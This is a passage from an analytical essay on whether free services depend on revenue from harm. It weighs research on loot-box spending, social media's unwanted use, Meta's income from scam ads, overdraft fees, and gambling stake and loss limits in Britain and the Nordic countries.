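The industry's defence is much stronger if the heavy spenders are wealthy people with an expensive hobby. Amano and Simonov had no data on players' incomes, ages or gambling problems, so the evidence on this comes from surveys.

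*Secondary analysis of loot box data* (Close, Spicer and colleagues, 2021) combined existing surveys of 7,767 people who had bought loot boxes. The top 5% of spenders, who spent more than $100 a month, provided half of the money. People who spent more tended to have higher problem gambling scores, with a correlation of 0.34 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no consistent relationship. The correlation between spending and earnings was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero.

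If heavy spenders were mostly rich enthusiasts, spending should have risen with earnings. But the correlation between spending and gambling scores is only moderate, at 0.34, so many heavy spenders must have had low gambling scores. According to Niche Gamer's *UK Study Concludes 5% of Lootbox Buyers Make Up 50% of Revenue*, about a third of the top 5% would count as problem gamblers. That share is much larger than in the general population, but the other two-thirds would not count as problem gamblers.

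The link with problem gambling is well established. A review for the charity GambleAware found it in around a dozen studies, with a moderate effect in each.

When poorer and richer people spend similar amounts, the poorer ones give up more of their income. *Loot box engagement* (Close, Spicer and colleagues, 2022), a later study of 16,000 gamers in the United Kingdom, found that lower earners spent a larger share of their earnings on loot boxes.

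This may help explain two results that seem to conflict. *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing* (Etchells, Morgan and Quintana, 2022) found no link between the amount people spent and their wellbeing. But Scimex's *Some players are spending more on loot boxes than they can afford* reports that another research team found that people who spent more of what they could afford tended to be more distressed. Fewer than 1% of people in that analysis reported spending more than their entire disposable income, although in a game with millions of paying players that could still be thousands of people.

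Many players are also too young to earn much. Meschik and colleagues surveyed 2,308 Austrian school pupils aged 10 to 19, of whom 818 had spent money in games during the past year. The top tenth of these buyers accounted for 61.4% of the spending. They spent an average of about €1,005 each, or €84 a month, while the median pupil had €50 a month to spend on everything. Their families were no better off than those of other buyers. Among the heavy spenders, 14.1% screened positive for gaming disorder, which involves losing control over how much they play, compared with 4.2% of the other buyers.

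Pupils who screened positive for gaming disorder provided 10.3% of the spending, and those who screened positive for gambling disorder provided 14.7%. Some pupils may have been in both groups, so the two groups together provided between 14.7% and 25%. This is close to the roughly 20% of gambling revenue that researchers attribute to narrowly defined problem gamblers.

But the Austrian percentages depend on very few people. At least one pupil reported spending €12,000, almost 9% of the total for all 818 buyers. If that pupil was one of the 32 who screened positive for gambling disorder, that one answer accounted for more than half of the 32 pupils' spending. The researchers also used an unvalidated German translation of the gambling questionnaire, and gave it only to the 103 buyers who said they had gambled for money.

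None of these surveys can establish that loot boxes cause gambling problems. People who already gamble too much may like loot boxes, or impulsive people may be prone to both. Experiments test causes better, and those in *What Drives Demand for Loot Boxes?* (Cordes, Dertwinkel-Kalt and Werner, 2024) suggest that common design features lead people to overspend.

Whether the gambling problem or the loot box spending came first matters less for the question of who pays for free games. If a man who already can't control his gambling spends his rent on loot boxes, the developer still receives the money. The surveys don't establish how often this happens, since not all of a problem gambler's spending is harmful.

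### What developers, players and critics think

Alha, Koskinen and colleagues interviewed 14 Finnish professionals, who saw few ethical problems with the free-to-play model itself and blamed particular companies for greedy designs. Some thought it worse to advertise a bad game well and sell it for €60 than to let people try it before paying. They worried more about children, who may not understand what they are spending.

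They disagreed about players who spend thousands. One manager argued that a sum that sounds shocking may be nothing to the person spending it, but that it is wrong to use someone's tendency to gamble against their will. That distinction seems sensible, but a developer that accepts it has to find out which of its biggest customers have such a tendency, and may lose a lot of revenue as a result.

These opinions probably make the industry look more united than it is. The six companies chose the interviewees, and most of the criticism came from people who had never worked on a free game.

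Players can be just as positive. In 2015 Alha, Kinnunen and colleagues interviewed 11 people who had spent money in free games, eight of whom had spent at least €500. They liked being able to try a game first, and described paying as voluntary. They also felt strongly that people who don't pay should have an enjoyable game and a fair chance of winning. So at least some heavy spenders don't mind paying for a game that others play for free, perhaps because they want challenging opponents.

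Other remarks from the same interviews fit less well with the idea that players chose freely. Some had kept playing long after a game bored them because they didn't want to waste the time and money they had already put in. Some could not understand afterwards why they had played so much. The researchers found their interviewees through a survey on gaming magazines' websites, which people who had given up gaming because of debt were unlikely to answer.

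Neely's *Come for the Game, Stay for the Cash Grab* (2019) is more critical. It distinguishes purchases with a fixed reward, such as a particular hat, from loot boxes and other kinds of purchase. According to the summary in Tampere University's *Loot Boxes, Microtransactions and Freemium Games*, Neely concludes that most of these practices are unethical, though with many caveats. Among other things, Neely objects to charging players to skip parts of a game or remove ads, because the developer is deliberately limiting anyone who doesn't pay.

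This objection concerns the people the argument from access is supposed to help. It can't apply to every limit, since there is nothing wrong with giving away the first ten levels of a game and selling the rest. It is more convincing when a developer adds an annoyance to sell relief from it. One can check whether the designers would keep the obstacle if nobody could pay to avoid it. In the game Amano and Simonov studied, a powerful enemy appeared about every four stages, and players opened more loot boxes when they reached one. The designers would probably have kept these stages anyway, because difficult stages are a normal part of puzzle games and both whales and ordinary players enjoyed the harder ones more. They would have no such reason to keep a timer that makes people wait six hours between games unless they pay.

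## Does revenue depend on harm when people pay with their attention?

A free-to-play game earns nothing directly from a player who never buys anything, but Facebook and YouTube earn money whenever such a person opens the app, because advertisers pay to reach them. This revenue doesn't require users to spend more than they can afford, so if these businesses depend on harm, it must be of a different kind.

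### How attention becomes revenue

What an advertising-funded service earns from one user depends on how long the user stays, how many ads appear in that time, and what advertisers pay for each ad:

Revenue = minutes × ads per minute × price per ad

Platforms usually set the price of ad space by auction. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) explains that Facebook adjusts each advertiser's bid for how likely the user is to respond. Suppose a shoe shop offers $2 for a click and a bank offers $5. If Facebook estimates that a user has a 3% chance of clicking the shop's ad and a 1% chance of clicking the bank's, the shop's bid is worth 6 cents and the bank's 5 cents, so the user sees the shop's ad. Data about what people read and buy improve these predictions, which makes each ad space more valuable. In early 2022, Facebook earned an average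 of $3.18 a month per user worldwide, and $16.10 in the United States and Canada.

The ad itself may be harmful. If a fraudster wins the auction, the platform earns money from the fraud, but it could reject the fraudster and sell the space to the next bidder. In the example, rejecting the shoe shop would cost Facebook about one cent, not six. Rejecting thousands of fraudsters would cost more per ad, because the remaining advertisers would face less competition, but the platform would still lose much less than the fraudsters had been paying.

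Data collection is harder to classify. If hackers steal a user's search history, the platform gains nothing, so its revenue doesn't depend on that harm. But some critics object to the tracking itself, which raises the price of ads. A platform that stopped tracking could still match ads to the page instead of the person, as printed newspapers do, but it would probably charge less for them.

The design of the service is most closely tied to revenue. When someone scrolls for an hour longer than they meant to and regrets it, the platform still earns money from the ads it showed during that hour. A newspaper funded only by subscriptions has less to gain from extra reading time, because a subscriber who reads for three hours pays the same as one who reads for ten minutes.

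### The case against addictive design

In 2021, Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez, whose work with Brady started the debate about deadly drugs, argued that social media companies wrong their users by addicting them. They blamed features such as the feed that refreshes when a user pulls it down, which sometimes shows something delightful and sometimes nothing, much like a slot machine. They also criticized Snapchat's "streaks", which count how many days in a row two friends have exchanged pictures, and feeds that never end, unlike older web pages, where readers reached the bottom and had to decide whether to go on.

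Bhargava and Velasquez's main argument is that addiction to social media harms users by damaging the capabilities that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum says a dignified life requires, such as bodily health, practical reasoning and the ability to live with others. It does this largely by taking up time that people need for sleep, study and friends. Bhargava and Velasquez accept that social media may do more good than harm overall, but reply that users could have most of the good without the addiction; people don't need an endless feed to message their relatives, for example.

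That is a good answer to someone who defends Facebook by listing its benefits, but it doesn't fully answer the argument from access, which is about money. A feed that ends might be just as useful but bring in much less revenue, and the company might then start charging for it. Knowing whether that would happen requires an estimate of how much revenue comes from unwanted use.

Bhargava and Velasquez also find the practice demeaning, because users supply the data that the platform then uses to hook them. The software records what keeps each person watching and shows them more of it. Music services also use listeners' data to choose songs, though, and few listeners feel insulted when a service finds one they love. The complaint seems justified only when a company tries to take up people's time regardless of whether they would want to spend it that way.

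Their remaining charge is that social media companies exploit users. Someone who wants to stop gambling can stay away from casinos, but the internet has a large and legitimate role in work, school and family life. A student whose friends arrange everything on Instagram can't easily avoid the app, and the company profits from that.

In *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, Castro and Pham (2020) assess markets instead of individual companies. They use two criteria from the philosopher Debra Satz, who asked why some markets, such as those in kidneys or child labour, seem objectionable when most do not. The first is whether a market tends to produce extremely harmful outcomes for individuals or society. The second is whether it reflects weakened agency, as when people don't understand what they are giving up or can't control their buying. Castro and Pham argue that the exchange of attention for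 free media raises concerns on both counts, and that governments should regulate it like other harmful, addictive products. Regulation need not mean a ban, since adults can still buy cigarettes and alcohol.

These arguments depend on the evidence that social media is addictive, and researchers disagree about whether it is. The main American manual of mental disorders, the DSM-5, lists gambling disorder but not social media addiction. Estimates of how common the addiction is also vary widely. Bhargava and Velasquez cite surveys that classified as addicted 12% of a sample of Chinese college students and 37% of the social media users in a sample of Indian students, but the research teams used different questionnaires.

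Much of the evidence of harm is also correlational, and it may be that unhappy people spend more time on their phones. Bhargava and Velasquez respond by citing studies that followed people over time and experiments, including one in which people who gave up Facebook reported fewer symptoms of depression a week later. These studies make it likely that heavy use causes some unhappiness, but they don't show that it gravely harms the typical user, which Satz's harm criterion would require.

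### How much of the use is unwanted?

Economists can avoid the dispute about diagnosis by asking how much people would use social media if they could keep to their own plans. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults (*Digital addiction*, 2026). The method is similar to that of the payday loan experiment, which Allcott also worked on. Participants installed an app that measured the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

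The researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit.

Other participants could set daily limits for each app that took effect the next day. Without any reward for doing so, 89% set limits, and average use in this group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks. Someone happy with their scrolling would have no reason to pay for a tool that interrupts it. Participants also kept underestimating how much they would use the apps, whereas experienced payday borrowers predicted their borrowing quite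 well.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used these results in a model of people's choices and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. If a platform earns the same amount from every minute, 31% of its revenue comes from use that people would have avoided if they could have kept to their plans. This rough harm share is close to the 36% for Ontario gambling when people at moderate risk are included.

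This figure could be wrong for several reasons. Minutes probably don't all earn the same, because a person scrolling half asleep may rarely click on an ad, or may buy more on impulse. The figure also treats every unwanted minute as harmful and every planned minute as harmless, but a teenager who planned to spend half an hour on Instagram may still feel miserable because of it. The participants were all adults recruited through Facebook ads, and the estimate rose when Allcott and colleagues adjusted the sample to resemble the US population. The share may also be different now because short videos have become more common since the experiment.

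The comparison with gambling is also misleading because a harm share measures where money comes from, not how badly anyone suffers. In the same model, self-control problems cost the average user $4.62 over three weeks. Forty-eight minutes a day for three weeks is nearly 17 hours, so each unwanted hour costs less than 30 cents. The loss is small because people who scroll too long mostly give up things they would have enjoyed only slightly more. Across all American users, the loss comes to about $20 billion a year. Allcott and colleagues cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value each year.

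The effects on wellbeing were modest too. People paid to cut back scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on a general index, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, anxiety and depression didn't change significantly. Six weeks or less may be too short to see such changes, and an average can hide serious problems in a few people.

Unwanted use is also much less concentrated than spending on loot boxes. In the social media experiment, 22% of participants lost less than ten minutes a day to poor self-control, 32% lost more than an hour, and 13% lost more than 100 minutes. The 32% must account for at least half of the unwanted time, but many others contribute to the rest. Most users spend some time on the service that they regret, which helps to fund it, and they get the service free, so the harm and the benefit largely fall on the same people.

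If its costs stayed the same, a platform would need a profit margin above 31% to survive without the unwanted use. A tool like the one in the experiment would reduce its revenue by only about 16%. The true loss might be smaller, because with less use the platform would have fewer ad spaces, and advertisers would bid more for each. So Bhargava and Velasquez are probably right that companies could remove much of the harm and keep the service free, but this depends on each company's margins and on what users need.

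### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

The $50 billion to $300 billion estimates are based on how much money people would accept to give up a platform while everyone else stays on it. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong comparison. A student might keep TikTok only because being the only one without it would be worse than having it.

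Researchers asked more than 1,000 US college students about TikTok, Instagram and, for comparison, navigation apps. Users wanted an average of $55 to give up TikTok for four weeks on their own, and $47 to give up Instagram. The researchers then asked what users would pay, or want to be paid, if all participating students at their university, including themselves, had to leave. On average, users would have paid $24 for everyone to leave TikTok and $6 for everyone to leave Instagram.

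| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would rather everyone left, judged by their payments | 60% | 46% |
| Users who said they would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use something because others do, even though they would prefer it didn't exist. When they asked users who wanted the platform gone why they still used it, 76% of the Instagram users and 40% of the TikTok users gave fear of missing out as their main reason. Only 5% of students wanted a world without navigation apps, so the results don't come from a general dislike of phones.

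Money was at stake in these choices only under certain conditions. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that the researchers promised to carry out the mass departure only if two-thirds of a university's students joined. Participants put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less, so doubt that enough students would join probably didn't create the result. But far fewer TikTok users said they wanted a world without it than their payments implied, which makes the 60% less certain. College students also depend more on what their peers are doing than most adults do.

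If the finding holds more widely, it weakens the first premise of the argument from access, because some people who use a free service would pay to be rid of it. But the finding doesn't show that advertising is to blame. People buy luxury goods with money rather than attention, yet in a survey included in the earlier version of the study, 44% of people who had bought themselves luxury brands preferred a world without those brands. A social network that charged a subscription could trap people in the same way, and it would also exclude those who couldn't afford it.

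Closing the platforms would also take away something some users like. About 40% of TikTok users and more than half of Instagram users placed no negative value on the platform.

### The California verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, had been negligent, and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or KGM. The plaintiff said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million to punish the companies, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

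US law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers focused on design. They criticized endless feeds and videos that start automatically, much as Bhargava and Velasquez had. Meta responded that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

In early June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7, and YouTube had also appealed by July 15, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta also said it would appeal a separate verdict in New Mexico, where, the day before the Los Angeles decision, a jury had set a $375 million penalty over harm to children.

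The California verdict is evidence that design harmed one young woman, but not that either company needs such harm to make money, which the jury didn't have to decide. The $6 million award is trivial for Meta and Google, but a thousand like it would cost $6 billion, and thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. If damages exceeded the revenue from the extra time people spend because of the harmful features, the companies would have a financial reason to remove them.

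### Do people mind the ads?

So far the ads have mattered only as the reason to keep people scrolling. A defender of the model might say that seeing the ads is a small burden in exchange for a free service, and a very large experiment supports this.

Since 2013, Facebook has shown no ads in the main feed to a random 0.5% of its users. In spring 2022, Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered users in 13 countries between $5 and $100 to stop using Facebook for a month, and 53,083 people answered. A random sample of those who accepted could earn the money. If ads make Facebook worse, people who see them should be willing to leave for less money than people who don't.

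The median user without ads wanted $31.95 to leave, and the median user with ads wanted $31.04, a difference small enough to be chance. Nils Wernerfelt, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight, a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, "We expected that people would not like the ads," but he concluded that they may not care much.

The study could reliably detect only differences of more than $3.18 a month, or about 10% of what Facebook was worth to the median user. That also happened to be Facebook's average revenue per user worldwide. The experiment therefore can't rule out that ads reduce Facebook's value to the average user by about as much as they earn the company. In North America, though, where ads earned five times as much, users' loss was probably well below that revenue.

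Five of the seven researchers worked for Meta during the study, which is a reason for some caution, although outsiders could hardly have run it. The more serious limitation is that the researchers tested the effect of ads, not of the business model. People in the group without ads still used a service that Meta had built to sell advertising, with the same endless feed. The researchers also didn't vary how much data Facebook used to target ads. Their result is good evidence that ordinary ads do most users little harm, but it is almost no evidence about the harm from tracking or addictive design.

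The same study also found that people who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people who didn't. Ads may send users to other websites or take the place of more interesting posts. Whatever the reason, Facebook has to hold people's attention with its posts and design, and it gives up some of that attention by showing ads.

### Meta's income from scams

Although the median user is indifferent, others can lose their savings through fraudulent ads. In internal documents, Meta staff projected that ads for scams and banned goods, including fake investments and illegal online casinos, would provide 10.1% of the company's revenue in 2024, or about $16 billion. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the prize-winning 2025 articles about these documents.

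Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected figure. Another document put yearly revenue from ads with clear signs of fraud at about $7 billion, a little over 4% of the total. Neither figure directly measures the share of revenue that comes from harming users, because many people see a scam and ignore it, and the damage to those who don't can be much greater than the few cents Meta earned.

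Meta banned an advertiser only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. If an advertiser looked suspicious but fell below that threshold, Meta charged it more to win ad auctions. These "penalty bids" make fraud less profitable and reduce the number of scams that users see, but Meta also earns more from each suspicious ad that still wins. Stone said that in tests, scam reports fell and total ad revenue fell slightly. Users who clicked on a scam ad were likely to see more of them, because Meta's ad-personalization system treated the click as a sign of interest.

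According to a document from February 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take measures that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue. In the first half of that year, that share was about $135 million of $90 billion in revenue. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Stone said that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

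Yet Meta also planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, and to 5.8% in 2027. These planned cuts are much larger than 0.15%. Meta may have expected legitimate advertisers to buy most of the ad space fraudsters left, or its other revenue to grow faster. Either way, it didn't plan as if its business would collapse without the scams.

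Advertising revenue doesn't explain all of Meta's neglect, either. In 2023, its safety staff estimated that users sent about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. Meta earns no advertising fee from those messages, so it seems to have been saving money on enforcement as well as protecting its income.

The clearest evidence comes from China, where Facebook is banned but companies can buy ads aimed at people abroad. Meta earned more than $18 billion from these ads in 2024, and calculated that about 19% of this came from scams and other prohibited ads. In the second half of the year, a special team cut the share to 9%. According to a document, Meta then asked the team to pause after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". Meta later disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about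 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

Ten percentage points of $18 billion is $1.8 billion a year, about 1% of Meta's revenue, and other advertisers would have replaced some of it. Meta could therefore have kept the team's gains without charging anyone for Facebook. SiliconANGLE's *Reuters' investigation claims Meta tried to deceive regulators over fake ads* (2026) reports that Meta also resisted verifying every advertiser's identity, partly because it feared losing revenue. A company that ends a successful campaign against fraud to protect 1% of its revenue can't use Kamm's excuse for businesses that merely tolerate a harm. Even if Stone's account is right, Meta still has to explain why it let the scams return.

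## Would people lose access if the harmful revenue stopped?

Meta halved the share of its Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and banned goods, then let it rise again, so nobody learned how Facebook would have managed without the money. Other businesses have given up such revenue for longer, often because a government made them. Their responses are the best evidence on whether that revenue was paying for anyone's access.

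A firm that loses harmful revenue might close the service, start charging for it, accept less profit, or find the money elsewhere. The argument from access works only if the service would close or charge more than poor users can pay. If the owners would simply earn less, the harmful revenue was adding to their profits and wasn't needed to maintain access.

### How overdraft fees pay for free accounts

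The strongest evidence for defenders comes from American banking. When a customer tries to spend more than their account holds, the bank can cover the payment and charge an overdraft fee, often about $35. If the bank instead refuses a cheque or a regular bill payment, it may charge a "non-sufficient funds" fee of the same size, and the landlord or shop that wasn't paid may charge a fee too.

About 9% of accounts are overdrawn more than ten times a year, and their owners pay 79% of these fees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress Repeals CFPB's Overdraft Rule* (2025).

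Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers whose accounts cost $60 a year each to run. Ninety of them overdraw 15 times a year at $35 a time, so each pays $525, or $47,250 in total. The other 910 pay an average of $14 a year in occasional fees. Together, the fees bring in almost $60,000, about what the accounts cost to run, so the bank can advertise free banking. Without the fees, it would need to charge every customer $5 a month. Real banks also earn money from lending out deposits and from card payments, so their free accounts don't depend on overdrafts alone.

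Much of this subsidy goes to people who don't need it. Only 1% of Americans with family incomes of $100,000 or more have no bank account, according to the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026). Few of the rest would give theirs up over $5 a month. Only 6% of account holders in that income group had paid an overdraft fee in the past year, compared with 17% of those with incomes below $25,000. But 21% of adults in the poorer group have no account, and a small change in cost could matter a great deal to them.

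### What happened when the ceilings came off

*Who Pays the Price?* (Dlugosz, Melzer and Morgan, 2021) measured this using a difference in how overdraft rules applied to banks. Around 2000, four states (Alaska, Illinois, Missouri and Tennessee) limited overdraft fees. In 2001 the federal regulator of national banks made clear that those banks could ignore the limits, while state-chartered banks still had to obey them. The researchers compared how the two kinds of bank changed their terms, then compared that difference with the one in states that had never had a limit.

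Once the ceilings no longer applied to them, national banks raised their overdraft fees by $1.72, or about 10%, relative to other banks. The share offering overdraft coverage also rose by 18 percentage points. On accounts that paid no interest, the minimum balance needed to avoid a monthly fee fell by about $195, compared with an average requirement of $542. The monthly fees didn't change.

Among the poorest fifth of households, those with incomes below $16,100, only 44% had a checking account. After the change, that share rose by 4.8 percentage points in the four states relative to the others. Better-off households showed no clear change. By 2003 that relative increase had grown to 8.3 points, and poor households had also become less likely to lose an account. If the fees had unpleasantly surprised the new customers, more of them should have left.

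The credit bureau records used in the study showed no sign of new debts, late payments or falling credit scores in poor areas either, although payday lenders don't report to that bureau.

These results support the third premise of the argument from access, that the disputed revenue pays for other people's use. A fee ceiling seems to have kept about one in twenty poor households out of the banking system. But the study can't show why those households opened accounts. Some may have done so because they no longer had to keep $542 in the bank, in which case frequent overdrafters were subsidizing them. Others may have wanted overdraft coverage so that a rent cheque wouldn't bounce, in which case they were paying for their own service without a subsidy.

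When a critic took Dlugosz and colleagues to mean that high fees were good for depositors, they replied in Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, "we are not saying that". They would prefer more competition and clearer prices.

The Durbin Amendment, a federal law that capped the fees large banks collect from shops when customers pay by debit card, had a similar effect. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Researchers* (2017) reports an estimate by two Federal Reserve researchers that 65.2% of checking accounts at the affected banks would have had no monthly fee without the cap, whereas only 30% did. The lost income had come from shops and harmed no account holder in particular, so banks apparently pass on the loss of harmless revenue too. A critic of overdraft fees therefore can't assume that shareholders will absorb the cost of ending them.

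### Banks that cut the fees anyway

More recent figures give the critics much more support. Starting in late 2021, many large American banks reduced or dropped their overdraft and non-sufficient funds fees. Revenue from the two fell from $11.97 billion in 2019 to $7.72 billion in 2022, according to the CFPB's *Overdraft/NSF revenue down nearly 50% versus pre-pandemic levels* (2023). Banks do not appear to have made up the loss by charging for accounts, since their income from monthly maintenance and ATM fees stayed at about $6 billion.

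People did not lose their accounts either. The share of households without a bank account fell from 4.5% in 2021 (RegReport, *Rate of unbanked households fell nationally to 4.5% in latest FDIC survey*, 2022) to 4.2% in 2023. ICBA's *FDIC* (2024) describes the 2023 rate as the lowest since the FDIC's survey began in 2009.

Unlike the 2001 study, this comparison has no group of similar banks that kept their fees unchanged, and other conditions were changing at the same time. Households had savings left over from the pandemic. Banks were also earning more from interest, which rose from 64.3% of their income in the first quarter of 2022 to 74.1% in the fourth. They may have kept accounts free because of this extra income, which might not last.

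It's also unclear how much of the harmful revenue stopped. *Bank Fees and Household Financial Well-Being* (Pagel, Sridhar and Williams, 2026) used customers' transaction records to study the changes that large banks made to overdraft and non-sufficient funds fees between 2017 and 2022. Households at every income level saved money when banks abolished non-sufficient funds fees. But when banks only relaxed their overdraft policies, only wealthier households paid less in overdraft fees. Those relaxed policies therefore don't show whether banks could do without the fees they collect from poorer customers who overdraw often.

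A few banks, including Capital One and Citibank, abolished both overdraft and insufficient-funds fees, and Capital One's accounts had no maintenance fee either, according to eMarketer. So a bank can offer free accounts without overdraft revenue, at least if it has a large credit card business.

The United States nearly got a proper test of this when the CFPB issued a rule on overdraft fees in December 2024. The rule required banks and credit unions with at least $10 billion in assets to limit the fees to $5, charge only enough to cover their costs, or treat overdrafts as loans with the usual disclosures. Congress overturned the rule before it could take effect in October 2025, and President Trump had signed the repeal by May 9, 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *With Trump signing repeal of CFPB overdraft rule, ABA to drop lawsuit* (2025). The CFPB can't issue a substantially similar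 rule unless Congress passes a new law.

Since then the cuts have stalled. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which campaigns for lower fees, calculated that overdraft revenue at the 20 largest consumer banks was 4.2% higher in 2025 than in 2023. BMO had lowered its fee from $36 to $15, and its overdraft revenue fell from $27 million to $2 million. In 2026 it raised the fee to $20.

Britain did impose common rules. In December 2019 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) made banks help customers who overdrew repeatedly, and in April 2020 it ended the much higher charges for overdrafts that customers hadn't arranged beforehand. The FCA's *Millions of customers together save nearly £1 billion* estimates that the 30% of people living in the most deprived areas saved £153 million in 2021. Some other borrowers paid more, according to the BBC's *Overdraft changes saved borrowers £1bn, says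 watchdog*. Accounts without a monthly fee remain common in Britain, so banks seem to have recovered part of the money from other borrowers rather than from all account holders.

### Lower stakes on British gambling machines

British bookmakers used to make much of their money from fixed-odds betting terminals, which the regulator calls B2 machines. Players could stake up to £100 on a single spin. The Gambling Commission's *Impact of B2 stake change* put the machines' revenue at £1.78 billion and their share of high-street bookmakers' profits at 58%. When the government proposed a £2 limit, the bookmakers warned that it would put 4,500 shops and 20,000 jobs at risk, according to Zarb-Cousin's *Bookies' warnings to government exposed as false*.

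In the year after the limit took effect in April 2019, revenue from B2 machines fell by 99%, to £12.1 million, according to the Gambling Commission's *Industry Statistics* (2020). Many players moved to B3 machines, which already had a £2 limit. B3 revenue rose by £435 million, a little over a third of the fall in B2 revenue. Betting shops' total income from machines fell by 41%.

Yet only 639 shops closed that year, leaving 7,681. The warning looked absurd then. It looks less so now, because only 5,669 shops were left at the end of 2025, according to Focus Gaming News' *British gambling yield reached £4.5bn in three months ending December 2025*. That is about 2,650 fewer than before the limit.

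It is impossible to tell how many of those shops would have closed anyway. The number of shops was already falling before 2019, and gambling venues were shut for long periods between March 2020 and July 2021, which is why Velvet Glove, Iron Fist (2022), a blog critical of the reform, warned against simple comparisons. Opponents had also predicted that gamblers would go online. Online revenue rose by 8.1% in the first year, but the total can't show whether the extra money came from people who had given up the machines.

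The limit was a blunt way to remove harmful revenue. If Orford and colleagues' estimates were right, at least half of the lost B2 machine revenue had come from people with few or no gambling problems. Those people lost a game they liked, and some lost their nearest betting shop. Most could still bet on horses in the same places as before.

### When revenue rose after a limit

In April 2025 the government limited online slots to £5 a spin, and in May it set a £2 limit for people aged 18 to 24. It had expected the companies' revenue to fall, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Online Slots Stake Limit* (2024). The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) shows that revenue was 12% higher a year later. The table compares the first three months of each year. It uses monthly figures from the Gambling Commission's *Gambling business data on gambling to March 2026* (2026), which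 cover about 70% of the online market.

| Online slots | January–March 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | £689 million | £773 million |
| Spins | 23.4 billion | 25.1 billion |
| Active accounts in an average month | 4.5 million | 4.8 million |
| Revenue per spin | 2.9p | 3.1p |
| Revenue per session | £4.01 | £3.82 |
| Revenue per active account per month | £50.57 | £53.59 |

The average active account lost about £3 more a month, even though revenue per session fell. Some companies changed how they measure the length of a session, and the recorded number of sessions rose by 18%, so losses may just have been spread over more sessions.

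The limit probably affected few spins. A slot game that keeps 5% of stakes earns 25p from a £5 spin, so average earnings of 3p a spin suggest that a typical stake was well under £1. The people staking more than £5 may still have been the ones in most danger. The totals could mean that these people are now losing less and new players are making up the difference, or that they have switched to more spins at £5.

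Revenue might also have risen faster without the limit. DCMS's *Government response to consultation on proposals* explains that the government introduced it alongside other measures, such as financial risk checks. The limit's effects are therefore hard to separate from theirs. The Gambling Commission expects the first findings from a formal evaluation by the end of 2026. The result is already clear enough to assess the argument from access, though, because the companies gave up high stakes and nobody lost access to online slots.

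### Limits on losses, and fewer machines

A person can lose a month's wages at £2 a spin, so a limit on losses is a more direct safeguard than a limit on stakes. In 2016 Norway's state-owned gambling company, Norsk Tipping, capped each customer's total losses at 20,000 kroner a month, then about $2,400, with lower caps on its gambling machines. It continued to offer its games. However, a cap that high restrains very few people, and a low earner could be ruined without reaching it. The government can also choose to accept less income from Norsk Tipping, which may be much harder for a company with private shareholders.

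Finland's gambling company, Veikkaus, is also a state monopoly. It has made players on its machines set personal loss limits since September 2021, and in 2019 it announced plans to cut the number of machines in shops and bars from about 18,500 to fewer than 9,100. *The effects of limiting access to gambling* (Buri, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2025) compares people who had played at a venue that lost its machines with people who hadn't.

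After a closure, the affected players staked 15.5% less on machines and 5.9% less on gambling overall. They moved about two-thirds of what they had staked on the closed machines to other machines. The heaviest fifth of gamblers also moved some of their money to other kinds of gambling, but still staked less in total. Casual players therefore lost little access, because there was usually another machine nearby, and heavy players were at least partly protected. Machines provided only 11% of Veikkaus's revenue in 2023, which made it easier for the company to do without some of them.

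Closing gambling machines may reduce gambling only while they are closed. When Central Finland switched off its machines for several months during the pandemic, gambling there fell by about 40% compared with a neighbouring district that left its machines on. It recovered once the machines were switched back on. Buri and colleagues had data only on what people staked with Veikkaus, and about half of online gambling by Finns takes place on foreign websites, so they could have missed people moving to those sites. They found no increase in Google searches for online casinos during the pandemic closures, which is weak evidence against such a move.

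### Free games without loot boxes

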